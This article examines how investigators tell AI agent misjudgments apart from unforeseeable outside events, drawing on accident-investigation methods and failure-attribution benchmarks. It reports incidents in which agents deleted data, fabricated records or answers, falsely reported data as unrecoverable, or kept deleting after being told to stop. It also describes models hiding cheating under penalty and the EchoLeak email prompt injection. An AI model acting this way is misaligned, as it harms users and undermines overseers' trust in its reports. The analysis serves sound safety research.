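# Separating agent misjudgment from unforeseeable shocks in AI agent failure analysis

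## What is the difference between an agent's misjudgment and an unforeseeable shock?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through tools, software or machines. Most agents today run on a language model. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the model takes an action, such as opening a file, running a command or placing an order, then reads the result and picks the next action. When an agent fails, investigators have to work out which parts of the failure, if any, came from mistakes the agent could have avoided given what it knew, and which came from outside events that nobody could reasonably have expected.

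Investigators work mainly from the run record, or trajectory, which lists the agent's thoughts, actions and observations in order. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 such records from software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the longest around 200 steps. A postmortem is the written investigation that follows a failure, and it should explain the failure and help prevent a repeat. Huang (2026) describes a typical subject for one in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. An investor spent days building a software prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit, and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented four thousand user records, and falsely told him that the lost data could not be recovered.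 Nothing in that account points to an outside event, but other failures are harder to classify.

### Good decisions with bad results

A misjudgment is a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had, or should have gathered, at the time, whatever the outcome. Decision analysts consider this elementary. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who describes every decision under uncertainty as a bet that is good or bad depending on the stakes and the odds. Baron and Hershey hold that information available only after the decision, including the outcome, is irrelevant to the decision's quality. Judging a decision by what was known beforehand is called ex ante evaluation, and judging it with knowledge of the outcome is called ex post evaluation.

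Decision and result can therefore come apart, which gives four cases.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | The agent picks the more reliable of two tools, and the tool works | The agent picks the more reliable of two tools, and the tool happens to fail |
| Bad decision | The agent deletes a folder without checking it, and the task still passes | The agent deletes a folder without checking it, and the task fails for want of the files |

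Consistently better decisions lead, on average, to consistently better outcomes, according to the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*. In a single run, however, a good decision can still lead to a bad outcome, or a bad decision to a good one.

Rahman and colleagues found a real run that fits the lower left cell. An agent hit a full disk while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the term Lucky Pass for a correct patch produced by a poor process. In that study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 77.3% and a Lucky Pass rate of 18.7%. The labels are based on automatic signals such as wasted steps and missing verification, so they identify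 sloppy work more reliably than they identify wrong decisions.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tests whether a chance result, once an agent has written it into memory as a lesson, changes the tool the agent picks next. Each of the experiment's 256 synthetic worlds contains a recurring task and two interchangeable tools whose reliability is recorded. A scripted earlier run uses either the more reliable tool or the less reliable one, and the experimenters then assign it success or failure. The experiment therefore includes all four combinations of sound or unsound choice and success or failure. The recorded reliabilities determine which choice was sound, so the outcome adds no information about that.

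Real run records don't include reliabilities, so somebody has to judge which steps were errors. Under the rules of Rahman and colleagues, a step is an error if it commits the agent to something rather than merely reading the environment, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task off every path that could still solve it. The earliest such step is the first mistake. Classifying runs by whether they contain a first mistake and whether they succeed gives four cells, which differ from those in the table above. A failed run with no first mistake wasn't necessarily caused by a shock. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and Rahman and colleagues describe those failures as building up gradually.

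Outcomes still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome is a reasonable first hint of a bad decision when a judge cannot see what the decision maker knew. A judge can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. With agents, there is less often a need to infer a bad decision from a bad outcome, because the run record shows what the agent observed. The record shows less directly what the agent should have looked up but didn't.

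### Exogenous does not mean unforeseeable

A shock is exogenous, meaning that its probability does not depend on what the agent does, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it when the agent acted. These two properties are easy to confuse. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes exogenous events as changing the state of the world much as actions do, but "beyond the control of the decision maker", each with a certain probability. An event can therefore be exogenous but hardly unforeseeable, because its probability is known.

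*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the same point formally. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.) At time t, the agent sees x, the part of the world that its actions influence, and h, the history of outside inputs so far. It chooses an action a before the next outside input, ξ, is drawn from a distribution P(ξ | h). ξ is exogenous because this distribution does not depend on a. It can still depend on h, so earlier outside events may make the next one likely, and an agent that attends to them can anticipate it.

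A tool outage is a common example of an event that is both exogenous and foreseeable. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failure episodes from the code-hosting site GitHub. The most common type, accounting for 315 episodes, was the failure of an external tool or API (the interface through which one program calls another). Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for agents that work in a command line, and found that 28 needed repair. In 43% of those 28, the problem was drift, meaning that a software package, a public API or a web page had changed after the benchmark's release. Neither figure is an outage rate, since GitHub users report failures and not successful calls, but both make it hard to argue that a broken tool comes as a surprise. Although nobody can predict exactly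 when a service will go down, knowing that services do go down is enough to justify a fallback.

The symptom of a failure does not establish whether the cause was exogenous. For example, a service with a rate limit caps the number of requests it accepts in a given time. An agent that sends requests in a tight loop and reaches the cap gets an error that may look much like an outage. The agent's own requests caused the error, so the event is not exogenous, and if the documentation states the cap, it is not surprising either. If other users of a shared account had exhausted the quota, the agent would get the same message, but the event would be exogenous. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, encountered while training an agent: an agent that runs arbitrary code can itself cause every kind of breakdown that its servers can suffer. A timeout may come from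 a crashed server process or from an infinite loop that the agent wrote.

In a fourth combination, the agent causes an event it could not have foreseen. For example, a correct, documented command may trigger a bug that nobody knew about. Such an event is neither a shock nor a misjudgment.

### The event and the response to it

An agent can still misjudge how to respond to a shock it could not have foreseen. Experimenters can isolate that response by causing the fault themselves. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) relies on separating runtime faults, which the experimenters inject into the environment, from reasoning errors intrinsic to the agent.

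Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared how four agents responded to injected tool faults. They gave the agents 30 multi-step tasks, injected a fault at a chosen tool call, and built another route to the right answer into every task. Over 2,100 runs, correct recovery ranged from 18.9% for the weakest agent to 67.6% for the strongest. Depending on the agent, 5.5% to 25.9% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. In one such run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750.

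How far such an answer is a misjudgment depends on what the agent could see. An agent can't mistake a refused permission for data, and agents failed honestly in 78.1% of the runs with that fault. When results were truncated but plausible, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the tool's reply carried an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under the paper's main prompt. When the reply carried a success status and "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. Inventing a value there is a plain misjudgment, because the model could see the marker. The half-empty table is a less clear case, which depends on whether a careful agent would have counted the rows.

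An agent can also mistake an outside event for something else. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments to improve how a system ranks advertisements. It mistook brief infrastructure incidents for failing training runs and dropped candidates that were still viable. The incidents came from outside the agent, but the agent decided to drop the candidates without retrying them. The engineers responded by extending the retry loop to distinguish infrastructure incidents from failing runs.

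### Faults in the deployment

That repair suggests a possible third class, the deployment fault, which is a failing of the people who built or ran the agent, such as granting it too much access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. Huang thinks most harm of this kind arises because people authorise a whole task and the software checks permissions one operation at a time, but nobody checks the operations' combined effect. A researcher at Meta told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would delete and to wait for her approval. Its memory system lost the instruction, and it kept deleting emails despite her commands to stop, until she killed the process. Huang puts a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in the same group, though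 Amazon disputes that its coding agent was to blame.

One failure can involve all three classes. Sethi and colleagues audited nine production frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added one sentence to their own prompt requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. If a model without such an instruction fabricates an answer after a tool fails, the fabrication is a misjudgment and the missing instruction is a deployment fault. If nobody could have foreseen how the tool failed, the tool failure is also a shock.

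Published counts show few failures with mixed causes, partly because of how researchers count. Li and colleagues labelled 51.7% of their GitHub episodes agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. But they had first split each report into steps with a single fault, so a failure with several causes would tend to enter the data as several episodes. Their non-agentic label also covers everything from the surrounding system to the outside world, so it does not separate a shock from a deployment fault. The scheme in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has nine categories and lets a reviewer name a primary cause and contributing ones. The reviewer may also leave a case open. For example, if two systems have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place, the reviewer may mark the episode as contested and assign it to nobody.

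### The purchasing agent

An invented case puts numbers on these distinctions. A shop uses an agent to order stock, and the agent has two options.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the order | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a missed delivery (with two suppliers, that both miss) | 5% | 0.5% |
| The same chance after a public strike notice | 40% | 4% |

A missed delivery costs the shop 4,000. The agent orders from one supplier, a port strike stops the delivery, and the shop loses 900 plus 4,000, or 4,900.

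In the basic case there was no strike notice, so the chances in the second row apply. In the variant, a notice was public before the agent ordered, so the third row applies. The costs, the agent's choice and the loss are the same in both. The strike is also exogenous in both, since the agent's order does not change the chance that dockworkers walk out. The cases differ in what the agent knew or could have found out. If the agent never opened the notice, it did not have that evidence, but we still have to ask whether it should have gathered it.

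### What depends on the label

The most immediate effect of the distinction is on what needs repair. Li and colleagues trace one symptom, a failed tool call, to three possible sources. If the agent invented a wrong argument, the agent needs to be fixed. If the request was valid but the service was down, the service needs monitoring. If the service returned a garbled reply that the agent never validated, a check is needed at the boundary between the agent and the service. Ezell and colleagues would choose categories on the same basis, placing each cause where it best helps someone find a corrective action.

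The label can also affect who bears the 4,900 loss. The shop's claim against the agent's supplier may depend on whether the strike came without warning or a notice had been public for days. Courts have their own test for this, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented.

The label also affects the agent's later behaviour, because developers train agents on their own runs and reward the successful ones. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, a run that timed out because the agent caused an infinite loop scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a run ended because the server crashed, the researchers removed it from training. A reward that records only success or failure would count both runs as failures, so someone has to separate them before training.

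## How do accident investigators find causes, and where do they stop?

Investigators of air crashes, chemical leaks and hospital errors have argued for decades about how to trace a bad outcome to its causes. Most of their methods are called root-cause analysis. The methods differ most in how they treat the operator, the person whose action came last before the loss. In an agent failure, the agent is usually in that position.

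### Working backwards from the loss

The five whys is the simplest method. The investigator writes down the problem, asks why it happened, asks the same about the answer, and goes on for about five rounds. In the invented case of the shop that lost 4,900, the answers might run as follows:

1. The shop lost the money because a delivery never arrived.
2. The delivery never arrived because dockworkers were on strike.
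3. The strike left the shop without stock because the agent had ordered from one supplier.
4. The agent had ordered from one supplier because that saved 100.
5. The agent put the saving first because the shop had told it to keep costs down.

Someone who asks at the second step why the dockworkers were striking gets a pay dispute instead, and never reaches the agent. Both chains could be true, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. NHS England and NHS Improvement teach the method, but their *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) calls the result a "very superficial review" and advises against relying on it for incidents in complex systems. ECRI's *Should We Be Asking "Why Aren't We Questioning This Method?"* (2017) reports a critic's complaints that the answers come from "off-the-cuff deduction" rather than observation and that the number of whys is arbitrary.

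Wood and Allford (2025), in *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, sort causes into levels. In their example, the immediate cause is that a pipe broke, the underlying cause is a defect in the maintenance programme, and the root cause is that the programme was out of date. An operator's mistake would normally count as an immediate cause, a symptom of something deeper. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that an investigator can find a single root cause or a small number of them.

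A fault tree is more exact. The analyst puts the loss at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins them when all have to happen. The analyst stops at basic events whose probability somebody can estimate. If the events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the shop's second supplier misses one delivery in ten, whatever the first supplier does. If the agent orders from both, the probability that the shop is left without stock is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. After a strike notice, it is 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%. If both suppliers ship through the same port, the events are not independent and these figures are too low.

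The agent's decision has no obvious place in this tree, since ordering from one supplier removes a branch. An analyst can add "the agent orders from one supplier" as a basic event with its own probability, as analysts often do with human error. But that probability only measures how often the agent does this, not why.

### Layers of defence and structures of control

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a loss occurs when the holes line up. According to Wood and Allford, the layers of defence at a chemical plant run from the design of the process through alarms, relief devices and physical containment to the emergency response. An operator's mistake is an active failure, which takes effect immediately. Latent failures, such as poor training or bad design, may have existed for years before the accident. The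 investigator asks why each layer did not stop the accident.

Aviation investigators use a checklist called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The operator's decision is therefore one entry among several, though it is still classified as an unsafe act.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to explaining accidents as chains of failures. In her slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, she lists fault trees among the techniques that assume a series of failures leads to the loss. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) denies that root causes exist. She argues that an accident results from inadequate control over a hazard, and that the investigator's job is to find out why the "safety control structure" did not prevent the accident. That structure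 includes everyone and everything that gives instructions and receives feedback, from regulators and managers to operators and automatic systems.

CAST, her method for investigating past accidents, starts by naming the hazard and the safety constraint that somebody should have enforced. The investigator then draws the control structure and records each controller's unsafe control actions, the reasons for them in the context, and any flaws in the controller's process model, which is its picture of what it controls. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The notes define the hazard as aircraft operating on wrong runways or taxiways, and the constraint as the whole control structure's duty to prevent that. An investigator who starts there has to look at the airport and air traffic control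 as well as the crew.

The concept of a process model applies easily to agents. The advertising agent that mistook infrastructure incidents for failing training runs had a wrong picture of the system it was running. An investigator using CAST would record the agent's decision to drop good candidates as an unsafe control action, then ask what feedback the agent had received and why that feedback did not distinguish incidents from failing runs.

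### Why the action made sense at the time

All of these methods let an investigator write "poor decision" and stop there. To prevent this, Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, proposes a rule that the investigator should find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. The rule depends on the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their goals, resources and limited knowledge at the time, and that most accidents come out of ordinary work that usually succeeds.

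Dekker gives five steps for the reconstruction. The investigator

1. sets out the sequence of events in the language of the trade, with as little psychology as possible,
2. divides it into episodes where necessary,
3. finds out how the world looked, and how it changed, during each episode,
4. works out which goals the people were pursuing, what they were attending to and which knowledge they were using, and
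5. only then redescribes the events in general concepts, linking each concept to particular evidence.

The third and fourth steps separate the data that were physically available from the data that a person in that situation could have noticed. Investigators often confuse the two. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were in a left turn. Dekker objects that such a list shows only that the data were available, not why two busy pilots missed the turn. An investigator who already knows about the mountain will find the relevant dials much more easily than the pilots could.

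A verdict of misjudgment requires this evidence, because whether an agent should have gathered a piece of information depends on what it had seen by then and on whether anything pointed to the need for more. However, local rationality is a claim about people, who, as Dekker puts it, do not come to work to do a bad job. Nobody has shown that a language model's actions always have reasons of this kind. An investigator can reconstruct what information the model had, but should not presume that its action made sense.

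Software engineers have adopted much of this thinking in the blameless postmortem. The people involved in an outage write a timeline, explain what they saw and expected at each point, list the conditions that contributed, and agree on repairs. Nobody gets punished for what they disclose. *The Infinite Hows* (2014), a post on the software operations blog Kitchen Soap, describes postmortems as established practice in web engineering but criticises engineers' use of the five whys. Drawing on Dekker and Leveson, it proposes asking how things happened instead.

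The case for not assigning blame is mainly practical. Wood and Allford observe that people who fear punishment hide the truth, and investigators who don't learn the truth cannot prevent the next accident.

### Choosing where to stop

Every cause has causes of its own. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, points out that finding the causes of an accident therefore depends on a pragmatic stop rule for ending the search. Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, compares the network of causes to cracks spreading across a window, and says that only the investigator decides when to stop looking. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) list as one of the "myths" of safety management the belief that investigators can find root causes and that these causes explain accidents.

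ValuJet flight 592 shows how an investigator's stopping point affects who is blamed. The aircraft crashed after leaving Miami in 1996, killing 110 people, because oxygen generators in its forward hold had caught fire. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had loaded them without safety caps. Prosecutors stopped there and brought charges. Dekker looks further back and finds that the hangar had no caps. Before that, the work card had told mechanics to cap any generator that had not been "expended". The generators they were removing were "expired", which meant something else, and 72 workers logged 910 hours on the job. An investigator who stops at the loading blames the mechanics, one who stops at the missing caps blames the contractor, and one who continues to the work card reaches the airline that issued it.

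These accounts are compatible. Whether a mechanic's decision was reasonable depends on what he knew, not on where the investigator stops. The stopping point determines whether the investigator examines anyone else's decisions.

Investigators stop for reasons that have little to do with causation, such as running out of evidence or money, or reaching something they know how to fix. Their method also affects what they find, an effect that an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls "What You Look For Is What You Find". Wood and Allford note that companies investigating their own accidents typically do not concentrate on organisational failures, because they have little motive to criticise themselves. Reason (1997) adds that "blame and train" relieves anxiety because managers can be seen to act, though it may not make the system any safer.

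### If the system failed, is anyone responsible?

One objection to tracing causes further back is that it can excuse everyone. If every action made sense locally and every failure has causes higher up, then "the system failed" excuses every component. The mechanic can point to the work card, and whoever wrote the card can point to the schedule. Dekker's principle strengthens the objection. He holds that people would not have done something unless it made sense to them, so asking whether an action made sense cannot distinguish careful work from careless work. Dekker quotes, and disagrees with, an aviation magazine editor who wanted mechanics to have some fear that bad work could lead to prosecution.

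Dekker answers that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive, because fear stops people from reporting bad news. He also objects to blaming managers instead of mechanics, and one of his complaints about HFACS is that it leads investigators to push blame up to the next supervisor and then stop. Wood and Allford are more moderate and would separate the investigation that seeks lessons from the one that establishes responsibility. Their no-fault rule protects individuals but doesn't necessarily exempt organisations.

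A better reply, I think many investigators would accept, is that explaining an action does not amount to approving it.

A CAST investigation produces a list of specific unsafe actions by specific controllers, so "the system failed" can only summarise its findings. Dekker's reconstruction likewise establishes what the operator knew, and someone can then compare the operator's action with what a careful operator would have done with the same knowledge. Neither method supplies the standard of care that a court needs, or that a developer needs when deciding whether to penalise an agent.

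The argument that fear of punishment makes people withhold information also needs adjusting for agents, because their logs exist whether or not anyone punishes them. But Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that heavily penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. The engineers who deployed the agent also have the same motives as anyone else to stay silent.

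### Factors and records for AI agents

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues adapted the human-factors methods to AI agents. They sort causes into three groups and list the records that would help an investigator test each group.

| Factors | What they cover | Records that help test them |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code around the model (the scaffolding) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs |
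| Contextual | The definition of the task, the tools, and the information available | User prompts, outside content the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making and execution | Reasoning traces, responses and actions, timestamps |

The records in the bottom row are also relevant to the other two groups, so no record in the scheme singles out a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. Their example is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), or fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). Such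 errors come closest to the incident, but in the framework they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds one is expected to look for those factors too.

Public information about EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reveals system and contextual factors but leaves the cognitive error uncertain. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to reveal confidential data. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to find out, and even a reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model reached its action.

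The framework helps investigators look in the right places, but it does not sort causes by whether they were foreseeable. It counts both a service outage and excessive agent permissions as contextual factors, although an unforeseeable outage is a shock and excessive permissions are a deployment fault. Ezell and colleagues also do not measure whether two investigators using the framework would reach the same result. The records investigators need may also be gone. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

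### The Kiro outage

Two public accounts of a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 stop at different points in the chain of causes. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

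The day after the report, Amazon published a statement confirming a December disruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. Amazon attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The statement omits how long the disruption lasted and whether Kiro deleted anything.

| Link in the chain | Source | Who stops there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Anyone who calls the outage an AI error |
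| The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | Amazon | Amazon |
| Engineers let the agent work without intervention, and no second person had to approve the change | Employees who spoke to the Financial Times | A senior AWS employee |
| Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week | Employees who spoke to the Financial Times | Employees who doubt the push for AI tools |

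The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". That judgment is about the people who set up the work and doesn't settle what the agent could have foreseen. No account includes an outside event, so nobody attributes the outages to a shock. People disagree about how much was due to the agent's misjudgment, how much was due to a deployment fault, and who was to blame for that fault.

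Amazon's admission about permissions is enough to establish a deployment fault. Its argument that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action is weaker. Broad permissions allow a deletion, but someone or something still has to choose it. If an agent makes that choice more often than engineers do, the agent is part of the explanation. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but neither the report nor the statement gives any rates.

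It is impossible to tell from public information whether Kiro misjudged the situation. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is an ordinary repair, but it is reckless to do that to a service in use. An investigator would have to know what the engineer asked for, whether the agent could see that customers depended on the system, and whether it checked. AWS wrote an internal postmortem, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS never released it.

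Amazon's repairs suggest that the misconfigured role it officially blamed was not the whole problem. Besides correcting the role, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which closes the gap the employees had described.

The accounts also conflict over a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had been involved in an earlier outage, and the newspaper quotes Amazon as saying "in both instances, this was user error". In its own statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements may be compatible, since Amazon also told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

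In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon traced the causes further. It said an AI tool had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer had followed the advice, and the company's systems had let the error spread more widely than they should have. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI.

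## Can the record of a run show whether the agent or its environment failed?

Outsiders cannot check what Kiro saw before the AWS outage, because Amazon never released its postmortem. Even with a complete run record, which lists what happened in order, somebody has to find the step where the run went wrong and decide whether the agent or its environment caused it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast an agent with a traditional program, which throws an exception at the point of failure. An agent can make a bad decision early, continue for dozens of steps and finish with a wrong answer and no error message. Language models are also partly random, so a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect in the agent, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment, or a mixture of these.

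Some researchers collect failed runs and search them for the agent's mistake, while others deliberately break the environment and test whether the record shows the fault.

### Searching for the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task that much later work uses. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents that work together on real-world questions. Given the log of a run, a method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

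Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replacing that mistake with a correct action, while keeping every earlier step and letting the later ones adjust, produces a new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes are decisive, the target is the earliest one.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts looked for τ′ by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done, rather than by rerunning the systems. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the log did not show whether the information was missing or the agent had missed it, so the experts had to visit the sites themselves.

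Every run in Who&When is also labeled with a responsible agent, so a run that failed only because a website was down would have no correct label.

The first results were poor. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best average scores, which came from different methods, were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

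Part of the difficulty is that one mistake makes later steps look wrong too, and the later steps often look worse. In one Who&When run, a wrong click takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spend the following steps on recovery attempts that go astray again. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method gives each step i an error score S(i), computed from a language model's internal representation of the step, and then adjusts it:

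S′(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. A later step gets more weight if the model's attention to step i was higher when processing that later step. γ sets the size of the correction. An early step therefore rises in the ranking when suspicious later steps depend on it. The method learns from failed runs without step labels, although Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned its settings on a labelled fifth of the data.

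*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work backwards from the step where the failure became visible. The model traces which earlier information fed that step and marks where each deviation began, spread or was repaired. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. At most four candidates remain, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run. Without the loop search, accuracy on the benchmark's shorter runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

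A third method, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), comes closer to separating an agent's error from a bad input by checking how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly reports that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. If the program's output had been wrong and the agent had passed it on unchanged, the error would have entered earlier. Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, BLADE beat a plain reading of the whole log by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but auditing how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it.

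Newer models need less help to attribute failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with a plain step-by-step prompt. The table compares accuracy at identifying the exact failure step without being given the correct answer to the original question. The short runs have at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130.

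| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best plain prompts of 2025, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Tracing how errors spread, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Passing scores back to earlier steps, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Plain prompt, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
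| Plain prompt, Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank them. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so a single run changes a score by 3.6 points, and the teams did not all test on the same runs. The rise since 2025 is too large to be sampling error, but the best methods still fail to identify the step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones.

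Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. A simple classifier reading Qwen 7B's activations identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the model's own answers with the best prompt. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the benchmark and the prompted model was not, so this training may explain part of the gap.

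### The first mistake in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake in each run. They count only decisions the agent commits to, "judged on what the agent knew then and not in hindsight". This method doesn't require anyone to imagine a successful version of the run. Of their 2,518 runs, 1,851 come from tasks in a computer terminal, 565 from software engineering and 102 from bioinformatics.

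Two people independently located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first. This is substantial for such a judgment and suggests that people can apply an ex ante standard to a log.

The annotators judged only the agent's thoughts and actions, not the observations it received. TRAVERSE, the benchmark built from these labels, can therefore show that an agent erred but not that its environment did. It may also miss an agent's failure to read available information. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent never opened the strike notice. That doesn't commit the agent to anything, so annotators can't label it as the error. Placing the order does commit the agent, but annotators must judge the order by what the agent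 knew, which seems to exclude a notice it never read.

The analysis of first mistakes also leaves out the many failed runs that had no single turning point.

When a failed run contains a first mistake, the steps that follow make it hard to find. Agents failed to recover in 69.5% of such runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. In software-engineering runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but only 35% of them were new errors, and the rest followed from something earlier. An investigator who searches the log for error messages will therefore often land several steps after the first mistake. Starting from the end of the log may reveal nothing, since 84.1% of failed runs in these two domains ended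 on a step that looked correct.

The environment also affects whether a mistake leads to failure. Software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from failing tests and error messages, which exposed what the software-engineering agents had missed. They describe their findings on recovery as directional because the samples are smaller.

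They then asked six large models to find the first mistake in each failed run among the 1,423 selected for the benchmark. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on terminal tasks, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software-engineering runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be enough for debugging an agent, but it isn't enough for assigning blame, since the step before a mistake may be a tool's reply. All six models now have successors, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

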